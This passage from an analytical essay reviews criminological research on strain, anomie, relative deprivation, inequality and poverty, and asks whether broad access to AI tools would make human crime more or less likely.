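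Such experiences lead to crime mainly through negative emotions, above all anger. As *A Pilot Study for Forgiveness Intervention in Adolescents With High Trait Anger* summarises, Agnew gives anger this central place because it stirs people to act, makes them care less about the consequences and creates a desire for revenge. Not every misfortune has this effect. In *Building on the Foundation of General Strain Theory*, Agnew (2001) argued that strains are most likely to lead to crime when they are severe, seem unjust, go together with weak social control, and give the person some pressure or incentive to offend.

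AI can relieve or worsen all three forms of strain. An AI tutor may help a boy who is failing at school, and an AI lawyer may recover a loss such as the tenant's deposit. But a bookkeeper may lose her job to a model that her employer asked her to train. If she thinks this was unjust, Agnew's theory predicts that she will be angry, and she may delete the firm's records on her last day even though she gains nothing by it. If she soon finds other work at the same salary, she would have little reason to harm her old employer under Merton's version, but Agnew's would still allow for revenge. Someone who lost the same job because the firm went bankrupt could lose as much money and blame nobody.

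Evidence about unemployed young people supports this emphasis on blame. *Reciprocal associations between housing instability and youth criminal legal involvement*, a review of 29 studies, describes work by the criminologist Baron on homeless youth. Unemployment made them angrier and more likely to blame an unfair market for their situation. When the anger lasted, their social circle shrank to others in the same position, which made them more likely to befriend people who broke the law. If this also holds for people who lose work to AI, how employers introduce the technology may affect crime as much as how many jobs disappear.

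### When money outranks everything else

Agnew moved strain theory towards individual psychology. In 1994, Steven Messner and Richard Rosenfeld instead asked why a whole society should have a high crime rate. They proposed institutional-anomie theory, according to which crime flourishes where the economy dominates family, school and politics. Messner, Thome and Rosenfeld (2008), in *Institutions, Anomie, and Violent Crime*, describe three signs of such dominance. People respect a good parent or teacher less than a good earner. Families give way to employers when the two conflict, for instance by abandoning shared meals because of work schedules. Market habits enter other parts of life, as when schools pay pupils for good results.

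Messner and colleagues expect this to raise crime in two ways. In business it is sensible to ask which method brings the best return, and people who think like this all day start to judge everything this way, including whether to obey the law. At the same time, families and schools lose the influence that might have restrained them. Neither effect requires anyone to be poor or to lack opportunities.

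Messner and Rosenfeld's theory gives little reason to expect that wide access to AI will reduce crime merely by making people more productive. If people with AI at home spend their evenings working, the economy will dominate family life more than before, and crime could rise along with incomes. If people use the gains to work less, or governments use them to protect citizens from market swings, crime should fall.

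Some evidence suggests that such protection matters. Messner and Rosenfeld found that countries which do more to shield their citizens from the market have lower homicide rates. But *Institutional anomie and societal variations in crime*, a critical appraisal of the theory, calls the relevant research quite limited and notes that many claims remain unexamined. Messner and colleagues also cite David Halpern's analysis of European surveys, which found that people were more often victims of crime in countries where people valued self-interest more, particularly where inequality was relatively high. Such comparisons between countries can't easily show whether selfishness or crime came first, since living among thieves may make people more selfish.

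Messner and colleagues acknowledge that the theory must also account for the substantial decline in European homicide over several centuries, even as market economies developed. They draw on the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who distinguished two kinds of individualism. As loyalties to clan and honour weaken, people may come to respect every individual, which makes violence repugnant, or they may care only about themselves. The selfish kind goes with a dominant economy. The distinction is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its supporters can explain a fall in violence by one kind of individualism and a rise by the other. Most of this also concerns killing, which is very different from invoice fraud. Research by Karstedt and Farrell, which Messner and colleagues cite, is closer to the subject. It applies the theory to the "crimes of everyday life", morally dubious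 acts that are not all illegal. The kitchen-fittings firm's false reviews would fit this category.

### What the tests have found

Merton's original version did badly when criminologists tested it. They usually asked young people what they hoped to achieve and what they expected to achieve, then checked whether those with the widest gap committed more offences. Featherstone and Deflem (2003), in *Anomie and Strain*, report that three studies Liska published in 1971 contradicted the idea, as did many other tests from the 1970s onwards. Some reviewers consider the theory refuted, while others describe the record as mixed or even favourable.

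Defenders of Merton's theory reasonably object that he wanted to explain why some groups have higher crime rates than others, while a survey of pupils at one school may include little difference in real opportunity. The tests also varied in whether they measured what people wished for or what they expected to get. A girl who would love to be a film star but expects to be a nurse may not feel frustrated. Still, the theory's failures in these tests are relevant to the claim that AI will reduce crime by opening careers, because that claim is a prediction about what individuals will do once they have better prospects.

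The criminologist Ruth Kornhauser raised a more basic objection in 1978. She argued that if the whole society teaches people to want more than they can have, nearly everyone is under strain, so strain can't explain why only some people offend. Marwah and Deflem reply that Merton thought people shared the ambition but faced unequal obstacles, so strain should be greatest where legitimate means are scarcest. That answers Kornhauser if people want to reach a certain standard of living, but it is less convincing if they want to outdo one another, because then even the well-off have someone ahead of them.

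Agnew's version has done better. In surveys, adolescents who report more strain generally also report more delinquency, though this depends partly on their friends and their moral beliefs. A single survey can't show whether the strain led to the delinquency or the reverse, because a boy who steals will soon have bad relations with his teachers. Studies that follow the same people over time handle this better. *Perceived injustice and delinquency* (Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues, 2012) is one such study, and it found strong support for the claim that a sense of injustice promotes delinquency by making people angry in the particular situation. Kondrat and Connolly (2023) tracked changes in perceived unjust treatment, anger and antisocial behaviour across eight years and also found support for Agnew.

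The size of the effect is much less clear. *The Empirical Status of General Strain Theory*, a conference paper that set out to combine all the studies since 1992, said that the theory's overall standing was still unknown despite a large body of research. *Strengthening Theoretical Testing in Criminology Using Agent-based Modeling* gives one reason. Strain builds up through countless insults, threats and disappointments, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect complete enough data on them. The same paper points out that Agnew's theory explains how people become motivated to offend, but explains little about when and where they will do it. Because it is a theory of motive, it leaves out most of AI's effect on people's ability to offend.

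The size of the effect matters because most people under strain do not offend. Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 lack legitimate opportunities and that 5% of them commit fraud, against 2% of the other 800. Blocked opportunity then more than doubles the risk, but 16 of the 26 fraudsters don't face it. If AI removed the obstacles completely and the 200 became like everyone else, the number of fraudsters would fall to 20, or by 23%. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but total damage would stay the same if each remaining fraudster did 30% more.

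The 16 fraudsters with good prospects are a problem for any theory of blocked opportunity, and real examples are easy to find. Merton mentioned university alumni who secretly paid athletes to enrol as students. Featherstone and Deflem argue that he had two theories, and that critics of one have too often rejected both. His theory of strain requires people whose opportunities are blocked, but his theory of anomie requires only a society that cares much more about winning than about the rules, so it can apply to the rich as easily as to the poor. Agnew's wider idea of strain can also cover well-placed people. *Rank, strain, and corruption among Chinese public officials* applies it to people who already have secure positions and some power, but who may still be furious, for example, that a less able colleague got a promotion.

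These extensions defend strain theory but weaken its support for the hopeful view of AI. The more the theory explains crime by people who already have good opportunities, the less reason it gives to think that new opportunities will stop them. Travis Hirschi, a leading critic, had objected in 1969 that strain theorists assume people will keep to legitimate means as long as they have them. A bookkeeper with a steady salary who adds one false invoice a month to the accounts is a counterexample. She doesn't need an AI model to give her a second career, and if the model makes false invoices harder to detect, she may add more of them.

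## Whether being worse off than others leads people to harm them

During the Second World War, the American sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed morale in the US Army and found that military police were more satisfied with their slow promotions than airmen were with their fast ones. He concluded that soldiers compared themselves with the men they saw every day. An unpromoted military policeman served among others who had not been promoted, while an unpromoted airman watched men like himself move up. Black soldiers in southern camps were also more satisfied than those in northern camps, even though the South was rigidly segregated. According to *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation* (Pettigrew, 2015), Stouffer thought they compared themselves with the black civilians around them, not with soldiers in the North, whom they never saw.

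Stouffer called this relative deprivation. It may explain why people with good prospects, such as the salaried bookkeeper who submits a false invoice each month, still feel aggrieved enough to take from others. But he came up with the idea after seeing his results and never measured it directly. Later researchers invented hundreds of measures, many of them incompatible.

Pettigrew defines a person as relatively deprived if he compares himself with someone, judges that he is worse off, and resents the difference as unfair. A man who sees his richer brother's car and judges himself worse off meets the first two conditions. But if he thinks his brother earned the car by working nights, and so doesn't resent the difference as unfair, he isn't relatively deprived, even if he badly wants the car.

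In 1966 W. G. Runciman, a British sociologist, added a distinction between personal and group deprivation. A nurse feels personal deprivation if she thinks her hospital underpays her compared with a colleague, and group deprivation if she thinks the country underpays nurses compared with doctors. Personal deprivation should lead people to act for their own benefit, including by stealing, while group deprivation should lead to protest and hostility towards other groups.

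### How closely resentment and harm go together

The largest test of the idea is *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, a 2012 review by Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues that pooled 210 studies with 186,073 respondents. They found more than 860 studies but discarded about three-quarters. In many of the discarded studies, researchers had inferred whether people felt deprived from something like income, without asking them.

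Across all the tests, the average correlation between relative deprivation and its supposed effects was .13, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average was .08 in the worst-measured tests and .23 in those where researchers asked about resentment, used reliable questions, and matched personal deprivation with personal outcomes and group deprivation with group outcomes. In 26 studies that also recorded income, relative deprivation, which reflects how people feel about their position, predicted the outcomes somewhat better than low income did (.18 against .12).

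These averages include outcomes such as depression and joining a strike, which have little to do with misuse. For individual behaviour, Pettigrew gives a correlation of about .12, or .14 when the studies measured resentment and personal deprivation. Even this category combines stealing and violence with drinking, skipping work and studying harder. Merely knowing that others have more seems to matter little. Smith and colleagues found a correlation with individual behaviour of .07 when researchers asked only whether people noticed a gap between themselves and others, compared with .16 when they asked how people felt about it.

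A correlation of .14 means that resentment accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour, which can still be a noticeable difference in a population. If 100 out of 1,000 people steal, and resentment and the inclination to steal both follow a bell curve, about 60 of the thieves will come from the more resentful half and 40 from the other half. About 440 of the 500 people in the more resentful half steal nothing. If resentment caused the whole difference, and access to AI made the more resentful half no more resentful than the rest, about 80 thieves would remain. With the best-measured correlation of .23, about 68 would remain.

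Whether resentment causes any of the difference is much less certain. Of the tests in the review, 691 measured people at one point in time and only 32 followed them over time. The correlations in those 32 were about the same size, which is mildly reassuring. But a short-tempered man may both resent his neighbours more and hit them more, and following him for five years won't show whether the resentment causes the hitting. As with strain, causation can also run in the other direction. Smith and colleagues cite a study of a small town near London where young people became known as criminals after minor offences, and this reputation kept them from getting what they had hoped for.

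Brown's doctoral thesis, *Relative Deprivation, Opportunity and Crime*, studied property crime using a 1998 survey of young people in Britain and interviews with 50 convicted burglars. Feeling deprived, especially of leisure activities, went with crime more often than actually having less did, but neither predicted crime well compared with more familiar measures. Brown suggests that some burglars compare themselves with friends who also steal. These friends have money to spend and can show a newcomer how to get it. If he is right, a legal income earned with the help of AI may not satisfy a young burglar whose friends still have more.

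### Paying to destroy other people's money

It is hard to tell from real thefts whether people harm those who are better off out of resentment, because a thief also gains what he steals. Economists have therefore designed experiments in which people gain nothing by harming others, or even pay to do it.

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. Everyone earned money by betting, but the two whose surnames came first in the alphabet got larger stakes and then a gift, and everybody knew this. The favoured players ended up with about £11 on average and the others with about £6. Each player could then secretly pay to destroy other players' money, at between 2p and 25p per pound destroyed. For example, at 10p per pound, a player with £6 could spend 50p to destroy £5 of a richer player's £11, leaving the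 two nearly level.

Most players (62.5%) paid to destroy other players' money, and the average player lost almost half their earnings as a result. Players were no less likely to do this at higher prices, though they destroyed noticeably less at 25p. Richer players were the main targets. Poorer players targeted money from favoured treatment more heavily than betting winnings, so they seem to have cared about whether others deserved their money as well as how much they had.

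The favoured players also burned others' money, which envy of poorer players can hardly explain. One wrote afterwards that he knew the others were going to "fry" him, so he burned their money first. Zizzo and Oswald acknowledge that such expectations complicate their results. In a later version by Zizzo, players could destroy others' money without any risk that others would destroy theirs. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of such experiments by Jeon and Mago (2026), reports that these players destroyed less and paid more attention to the price, but still tended to reduce inequality.

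Other experiments removed the inequality. In *The pleasure of being nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) gave two players amounts of money that were equal on average and let each destroy the other's at no cost. In one version, the victim always knew what the other player had done. In another, a random draw might also destroy some of the money, so the victim couldn't be sure the other player was responsible. The table shows how often people destroyed money in this and similar experiments, as reported by Jeon and Mago.

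| Situation | How often people destroyed money |
|---|---|
| Repeated rounds, victim knows who did it | 8.5% of decisions |
| Repeated rounds, chance may be to blame | Almost 40% of decisions |
| Single round, victim knows who did it | 10% of players |
| Single round, chance may be to blame | 25.8% of players |
| Only one player can destroy | 0%, 4%, 11% and 15.5% in four experiments |
| Either player can strike first and disable the other | About half the players in one experiment, a rate of 77.8% in another |

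A minority of people will harm a stranger who is no better off than they are, and many more will do it if they can hide it or fear the stranger will strike first. Both conditions are relevant to AI. The kitchen-fittings firm's false reviews resemble the version with the random draw, because the rival across town can't tell an invented complaint from a real one. A model that writes more convincing reviews makes it easier to hide that they are fake, even if the firm is no more envious of its rival than before.

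Supporters of wide access have a better argument when people harm others out of fear. In one of the first-strike experiments, players could also defend themselves, and most of those who had previously chosen to strike chose the defence instead. If AI gives people cheap and reliable protection, some may stop harming rivals pre-emptively, even if they become neither richer nor less envious.

The evidence that inequality itself drives people to destroy what others have is weak. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in total. People destroyed others' money in about 30% of opportunities, but they did not reliably do so more often when others had more. Zizzo had helped design the original experiment, so he was unlikely to be looking for this result. He and his colleagues warn that the analysis may have missed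 real effects of inequality because the studies differ so much.

Fair procedures made a clearer difference, reducing the frequency of destruction by about nine percentage points in money-burning and similar games. This agrees with the surveys, where resentment at a gap was a stronger predictor than the gap itself. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which some workers received nothing because of a discriminatory rule that ignored how well they had worked. These workers destroyed more of their co-workers' money than unpaid workers did under other rules, although the co-workers had not made the rule. In another experiment, poorer players destroyed much less when they could move up, particularly if they could do so by effort rather than luck. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for the hopeful view of AI, but the players had to have a real chance of moving up.

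The finding that some people pay to harm others has held up in many countries, and Karakostas and colleagues found no sign that journals had exaggerated it by favouring dramatic results. Field experiments found more destruction than laboratory experiments did. In one with Bolivian farmers, the rate was 55%, and more productive farmers were likelier targets. These results don't show that three people in ten would harm a neighbour given the chance, because the sums are mostly small and some participants may press the "eliminate" button out of boredom. Players destroyed significantly less when researchers gave them another activity alongside the game.

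### Sabotage, cheating and theft

Outside the laboratory, people who damage a rival usually hope to gain something, if only a better rank. Contest experiments come closer to this. In some that Karakostas and colleagues include, participants do a task for pay and can then underreport their rivals' scores. In others, several employees compete for a prize, and each can pay to reduce the others' output. Part of this sabotage is ordinary self-interest, because it raises the saboteur's chance of winning. Karakostas and colleagues therefore subtracted the amount a purely selfish player would choose from their measure of destruction. People sabotaged rivals in contests more often than they destroyed money in money-burning games, but the total damage was not clearly greater.

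People can care about rank even when no money depends on it. Gary Charness, David Masclet and Marie Claire Villeval published an experiment in 2014 in which everyone earned the same fixed wage and learned how their performance ranked. Some participants still paid to sabotage others' work or inflate their own scores. This result supports the critics of wide access more directly than the money-burning games do, because equal pay did not stop people from cheating to improve their rank.

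People who harm others aren't always the ones who are worse off. In another experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, players first competed and could then destroy each other's money. Winners treated losers more harshly than losers treated each other, which resentment at being worse off doesn't explain. The researchers thought that competing had made people more hostile, and a follow-up study pointed to spite and fear that the other player would attack.

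Theft for material gain may depend more on need than on rank. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton et al., 2023) reports four online experiments with 1,000 British and American adults. Each round, players could cooperate for a small gain, work alone for no gain, or try to steal, which might bring a large gain or a larger loss. Some players lost money for every round they spent below a set number of points, much as someone who can't pay the rent may lose their home. In the third experiment, falling below this line more than tripled the odds that these players would steal, but it made no difference for players who faced no such penalty.

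The fourth experiment added inequality. In some groups, everyone started with 205 points, just above the line at 200. In others, half the players started below the line and half well above it. Radkani and colleagues found no clear difference in stealing over the whole game. In the first four rounds, before the groups had become more alike, the odds of stealing were about twice as high in the unequal groups, but the evidence was weak and the difference appeared only where falling below the line carried a penalty. Players never saw how many points the others had, so inequality could affect them only by pushing some of them into need, not through envy. Whether it works the same way in whole countries is a separate dispute about inequality and crime rates.

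Together, the two kinds of experiment fit the critics' prediction that higher earnings from honest work would reduce theft out of need, but would reduce sabotage between financially comfortable rivals much less.

### Harm on behalf of a group

Some misuse has no material aim, as when an extremist attacks a power grid. Group deprivation is more relevant in such cases. Pettigrew reports an average correlation of .15 between relative deprivation and collective behaviour, and .23 in the 18 best-measured tests. But collective behaviour includes signing petitions and joining strikes as well as rioting and approving of political violence, so these figures can't show how many people become attackers out of resentment.

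A personal grievance can also lead to a group one. In surveys from four western European countries, people who felt personally deprived were more prejudiced against immigrants, and a belief that their group was losing out accounted for the whole effect. Someone who loses a job to automation might similarly come to blame foreigners.

Critics of the theory point out that hardship often fails to produce violence. Pettigrew cites a study of Northern Ireland from 1922 to 1985 that found no link between unemployment and political killings. He replies, reasonably, that unemployment rates don't measure what people felt. He adds that the people who protest are often the better-off members of a disadvantaged group, because they have more contact with people who are ahead of them. This is a good defence of the theory, but it means education and better jobs could at first give some people more reason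 to be angry.

The best-known example of well-educated extremists comes from *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), by the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, who collected biographies of several hundred violent Islamists. Nearly half of those whose university subject they could establish had studied engineering, a far higher share than among students in general. Gambetta and Hertog attribute this partly to relative deprivation. Engineering was a prestigious degree in much of the Middle East and North Africa, but from the 1970s many of these countries could not offer graduates the careers they had been led to expect. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers found work more easily, they were not unusually common among the extremists.

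Frustrated ambition doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Engineers were also unusually common among Islamist extremists who had grown up in the West, where engineers had better prospects, and among violent right-wing extremists, but not among left-wing ones. Gambetta and Hertog concluded that certain traits, such as a strong preference for order and clear answers, also mattered. An AI model that finds clients for an unemployed engineer might remove his frustration, but it wouldn't change these traits. Almost no frustrated engineers join violent groups, so even a strong pattern among extremists is little help in predicting whether a particular engineer will.

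Experiments show how much group hostility depends on what other people do. Jeon and Mago report that adolescents in eastern Slovakia were more than twice as likely to copy a peer's destructive choice if the victim belonged to the Roma minority. When their peers behaved peacefully, the discrimination almost disappeared. Giving every adolescent the same AI tool would not remove this peer influence, and could strengthen it if some of them used the tool to spread hostile messages.

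### Whom people compare themselves with once they have AI

If people resent those they see, access to AI relieves resentment only when they catch up with the people they compare themselves with. A bookkeeper who could never afford her competitor's software may stop resenting him once both use the same model. She probably never resented an AI company for having a model it hadn't released. So the gap between her and her competitor may matter more than the gap between the public and the leading AI companies.

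The bookkeeper can catch up and then fall behind again when her competitor pays for a better model. Most ChatGPT users are on the free service, so many could fall behind this way. If Stouffer's finding about airmen applies here, rapid progress could even make people feel worse off, because those who gain little from AI will see people like themselves gaining a lot. None of these studies tested what happens when new models keep reopening the gap, so this is a plausible extension of the theory, not a finding.

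Such gaps may cause less anger than critics expect. Smith and colleagues describe a model by the psychologist Robert Folger, in which people feel resentful when they can imagine a fairer process giving them a better outcome and see little chance of improvement soon. If downloadable models catch up with the best public ones in about three months, the bookkeeper can expect her disadvantage to end soon. She has more reason for resentment if a company approves her competitor for a stronger model and refuses her without explanation. The experiments on fair procedure support this, since people were more destructive when the rules were unfair.

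Some people will compare themselves with their own past rather than with other people. In the studies of individual behaviour that Pettigrew reviews, the strongest correlation, .31, came from people who resented their present situation when they compared it with their past. A translator who earned $4,000 a month before AI and earns $2,000 now is worse off than she was, even if she has the same model as every other translator.

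Wide access could still protect people from their neighbours' envy. Jeon and Mago report that among Ethiopian farmers, destruction was associated with income gaps, more strongly with absolute gaps than with proportional ones. It was also associated with slower adoption of new farming methods. The study can't show which caused which, but farmers may avoid a new method when they expect their neighbours to punish them for getting ahead. That would favour giving a whole village access to AI at once, so that nobody stands out, provided that larger farms don't gain so much more from it that the gaps widen anyway.

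## Whether inequality or poverty better explains crime

Comparisons between countries test on a much larger scale whether gaps between people lead to harm. Crime should be high where incomes are far apart if people steal because others have more, and high where many people are poor if they steal because they lack things. In an invented example, everybody in one town earns $1,000 a month and struggles to pay the rent, while in another town half the people earn $4,000 and half earn $12,000. The first town should have more theft if poverty is the cause, and the second should have more if inequality is. Real places are seldom this easy to compare, because countries with wide income gaps tend to have many poor people as well. This is one reason the dispute has lasted for decades.

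### Measuring gaps and measuring lack

Most researchers measure inequality with the Gini index. In a large population, it runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all the income. The Gini is half the average difference in income between two people drawn at random, divided by the average income. The same person can be drawn twice, so for the two brothers who earn $2,000 and $4,000 a month, the four possible draws give differences of $0, $2,000, $2,000 and $0. The average difference is $1,000, and half of that divided by their average income of $3,000 is about 0.17. The Gini is 0 for the town where everyone earns $1,000 and 0.25 for the richer town.

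If AI doubled both brothers' incomes, the dollar gap between them would double, but their Gini index would stay at 0.17 because it depends only on proportions. If AI instead added $2,000 to each income, the gap would stay the same, but the Gini would fall to 0.10. So a researcher who relies on the Gini can miss resentment over the dollar gap.

Poverty also has two meanings. *The Poverty-Crime Nexus Revisited* (Dunn, 2023) distinguishes absolute poverty, defined as living on less than $1.90 a day at 2011 prices, from relative poverty, defined as having less than half the national median income. Doubling every income would reduce absolute poverty but leave relative poverty unchanged, because the median would double too. Relative poverty is therefore close to a measure of inequality, and its correlation with the Gini coefficient was .83 across Dunn's 105 countries. But the two can change separately,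 as they did in Britain between 1997 and 2010, when governments reduced relative poverty by directing money to poorer families while inequality across the whole population stayed about the same.

Dunn found that both kinds of poverty were associated with more theft, mugging, homicide and partner violence. He thinks this fits the view that inequality raises crime and economic development does not, but a simple theory that need drives crime would also predict much of this pattern.

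A result for countries also cannot be read as a result for individuals. Suppose that in every country 5% of poor people steal and 1% of everyone else does, and that how much others have does not affect anyone's decision to steal. In a country where 10% of people are poor, 1.4% of the population will steal. In a country where 20% are poor, 1.8% will. The second country will probably also have the higher Gini, so crime will appear to rise with inequality even though envy plays no part.

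Comparing individuals can also mislead, because a problem such as addiction can lead a man into both poverty and crime. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that American men in the bottom tenth of incomes are 60 times as likely to receive a prison sentence within five years as men in the top tenth. In Sweden, which has narrower income gaps and a generous welfare state, they are 20 times as likely. These ratios don't show whether giving poor men money would reduce the crimes they commit.

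### The dispute over countries

In 2002 the economists Fajnzylber, Lederman and Loayza found that inequality raises both homicide and robbery. Their evidence looked stronger than earlier comparisons because they allowed for country effects, the traits of a country that stay much the same over the years, such as its culture. This method compares Brazil, for example, in its more unequal years with Brazil in its less unequal years, rather than with Norway. Dozens of later authors cited the result.

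In *Inequality and violent crime*, Neumayer (2005) repeated the analysis for robbery and violent theft, using police figures from Interpol for 1980 to 1997. For the countries that Fajnzylber and colleagues had studied, he also found a statistically significant effect of inequality. But their source covered at most 37 countries and over-represented rich ones. When Neumayer included every country with usable data, 50 or 59 depending on the version, the effect was no longer significant. It was significant again only when he used a method that also compares countries with one another, and a standard test rejected the assumption behind that method. So unequal countries do seem to have more robbery, but Neumayer found no good evidence that robbery increases when a country becomes more unequal.

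This does not show that inequality has no effect. Inequality usually changes slowly, so eighteen years of data may contain few large changes, and errors in the income figures make a real effect harder to detect.

Even a reliable link between inequality and crime would not prove that resentment was the cause. As Neumayer notes, many economists expect inequality to raise robbery because it concentrates wealth and so gives robbers better targets. In this explanation, robbers act because the takings are worth the risk, not because they mind being poorer than their victims, and they would do the same if they were rich.

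Researchers have had a similar dispute about homicide. Nivette (2011), in *Cross-National Predictors of Crime*, pooled earlier research and found that inequality was among the strongest predictors of a country's homicide rate, though most of the studies covered a single point in time. Pridemore (2011), in *Poverty Matters*, objected that such studies had left out poverty, the most consistent predictor of homicide in research within the United States. He reproduced the results of two of them, then added a measure of poverty. The link between inequality and homicide disappeared in two of his three models.

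Dunn has a good reply, which is that Pridemore measured poverty by infant mortality, an indicator of health rather than money. Dunn cites earlier work in which infant mortality correlated more closely with relative poverty (.74) than with absolute poverty (.54). If that is right, Pridemore partly replaced one measure of inequality with another, and we can't tell from his result whether it is poverty or inequality that matters.

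### Mexico's drug war

Comparing places within one country avoids many of these problems, because the places share laws and a national culture. But it doesn't account for crime's effect on inequality. If the richest families leave a violent town, incomes there become more equal, and a naive comparison will link equality with murder. *Income inequality and violent crime* (Enamorado, López-Calva and colleagues, 2016) dealt with this problem in a study of more than 2,000 Mexican municipalities over 20 years.

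They used an instrument, a stand-in for inequality that local crime could not have affected. They took each municipality's starting incomes and calculated what its Gini would have become if those incomes had followed national trends. Suppose that across Mexico the incomes of the poorest tenth grew by 30% and those of the richest tenth by 10%. Applying these rates to a town's starting incomes gives a predicted Gini, which differs from town to town because the towns started with different mixtures of rich and poor. A murder in one town can't alter a national trend, so if killings rise where the predicted Gini rises, rich families moving away is not the reason.

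Between 2007 and 2010, a one-point rise in the Gini on a scale of 0 to 100 increased the rate of drug-related homicide by more than 36%. In an earlier version of the paper, which Enamorado, López-Calva and colleagues (2015) circulated a year before, simple comparisons without the instrument showed fewer homicides where inequality rose. That version also found that inequality had no effect on other homicides during the drug war.

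The last finding makes envy an unlikely explanation, because resentment of richer neighbours should have raised other murders too. Enamorado and colleagues think that drug gangs multiplied and offered work just as crime became more profitable, legal jobs grew scarcer and the police became less likely to catch criminals. Inequality then had a larger effect because joining a gang had become easy.

But inequality can't explain the surge in killings. Most municipalities became more equal between 2005 and 2010, yet drug-related killings in Mexico rose from 2,826 in 2007 to 16,414 in 2011. At most, inequality helps explain where the killing was worst. The method also assumes that a town's original incomes affected later killings only through inequality, which is doubtful if gangs recruited wherever many people had started out poor.

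### Averages over many studies

Perhaps inequality matters in some regions and hardly at all in others. Kim, Seo and Hong (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Income Inequality and Crime in Europe*, found an average correlation of .171 across only ten results, which means that inequality accounted for about 3% of the variation in crime. The link was significant in eastern and northern Europe, and weak or absent in the west and south. Kim and colleagues suggest that European welfare systems soften the effects of being poor. If they are right, relief from need protects these countries, and people there may care about their status as much as people anywhere.

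By contrast, *Inequality and crime in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Schargrodsky and Freira, 2023) found that only inequality had a robust link with crime there, while the link with poverty was weaker and unstable. A study of 36 wealthy countries over 18 years also linked inequality to lethal violence, according to the Swedish university KTH's account of the research, *Violent crime linked to wealth gap in richest countries* (2025). The study found that higher incomes brought no lasting fall in crime, much as Sorokin had observed of earlier economic growth.

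The broadest study of the question, *Revisiting the Income Inequality-Crime Puzzle* (Pazzona, 2024), pooled 1,341 estimates from 43 studies in economics journals. The estimated effect of inequality on crime ranged from .007 to .123, depending on the method. Pazzona calls this statistically significant but economically insignificant. If these figures are read as partial correlations, as is usual, even .123 would mean that inequality accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in crime that other measured factors leave unexplained.

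Pazzona's figures account for publication bias, which arises because journals prefer striking results and researchers often don't submit dull ones. Small studies give imprecise estimates, so their results look striking only when the estimates happen to be large. If less precise published estimates tend to be larger, some dull results are probably missing. Pazzona measured this pattern and extrapolated from it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. He found limited evidence of publication bias. He also examined which features of a study were associated with higher estimates, and found that leaving out relevant variables distorted the results.

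Two of his findings fit poorly with a simple theory of need. Estimates were higher when researchers used measures of inequality that respond to changes in the middle and at the top of the income distribution, where people are not short of food. Inequality also affected more than property crime, though it should affect only property crime if thieves are merely calculating what they can gain. Rivalry among people who are comfortably off may therefore contribute to crime, but the effects are too small to support a strong conclusion.

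Some critics think that averages of this kind are close to worthless. In the blog post *Meaningless Means*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) compare them to an average effect of walking. Walking can bring someone closer to the kitchen, burn calories or take them over a cliff, and no single number describes all of these. They also argue that the errors in bad studies don't cancel out, because they often lean the same way. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) says a reader should take such an average only "as evidence that there are numbers".

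The objection was about psychology and related fields, but it also applies here. If inequality has a large effect on gang killings in Mexico and none on burglary in France, the average effect will be small and wrong for both places. The same objection applies to the pooled surveys of resentment and the pooled money-burning games. Pazzona partly answers it by trying to explain the differences between studies, looking for features that raise or lower the estimates.

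The bias from averaging partial correlations seems less serious. Stanley, Doucouliagos and Havranek (2023) showed that every such average is biased, but the bias is small when the original studies have 200 or more observations, and a simple correction removes most of it for smaller studies. The average across the 43 studies is a poor guide to any particular country, but it counts against the claim that inequality is a strong and general cause of crime, because such an effect should have shown up more clearly.

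### What happens when people in need lose or gain money

Researchers can test the effect of need more directly when governments give money to one group and withhold it from an almost identical one. A 1996 American law did this by accident. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) pays cash to poor families with a disabled child and to poor disabled adults. Under the law, children on SSI who turned 18 after 22 August 1996 had to pass a medical review under stricter adult rules, while nearly all who turned 18 earlier moved to the adult programme without one. People born a few months apart are otherwise much alike, so a jump in crime at the cutoff is probably due to the lost benefit. In *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?* (2022), Deshpande and Mueller-Smith followed both groups through two decades of court and prison records.

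Turning 18 after the cutoff raised the chance of losing the benefit by 36 percentage points, and the average number of criminal charges rose from 2.04 to 2.21. Most people in the later group would have kept or lost their benefits regardless of their birthday, so Deshpande and Mueller-Smith divided the increase by 0.36 to find the effect on those who lost the money because of the new rule. These people lost nearly $10,000 a year and faced an average of about 2.5 charges over the two decades, an increase of about 20%.

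After young people lost the benefit, charges for crimes that bring in money, such as theft, burglary and fraud, rose by 60%, while other charges rose by only 10%. Some found work, but losing the benefit was twice as likely to lead to a charge for a money-making crime as to steady employment at the minimum wage or above. Among women, charges for fraud and forgery clearly rose. These charges were mostly for bad cheques, retail fraud and identity theft.

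Money-making crime also includes drug dealing and prostitution, which need not involve taking from anyone, so the 60% does not measure predation alone. Still, theft increased the most for both men and women.

Emergency aid in Chicago had more mixed results. People facing eviction or a utility shut-off could phone a call centre, which referred eligible callers to local agencies if any had money that day. Because funding was unpredictable, eligible callers who phoned when money was available were much like those who phoned when it wasn't. Palmer, Phillips and Sullivan (2018), in *Does Emergency Financial Assistance Reduce Crime?*, found that police arrested callers who phoned when money was available 51% less often for violent crimes. But their arrests for property crime rose, mostly for shoplifting by heads of families about a year after the call. Palmer and colleagues suspect that help with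 a deposit led some families to sign leases they couldn't afford, and that they then stole to keep up with the rent.

Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend, which comes closer to giving everybody the same thing. Watson, Reimer and Guettabi (2019), in *Universal Cash and Crime*, found that property crime fell by 8% after the payment, while violent crime did not change and substance abuse incidents rose by 10% over four weeks. Because the payment leaves the dollar gaps between recipients unchanged, the fall in property crime fits an explanation based on need better than one based on rank. The fall also seems to have been brief. ISER's *PFD study shows little impact on crime* (2019), a summary from the institute where the three worked, says the data came from police reports in Anchorage and that the changes were small over a whole year.

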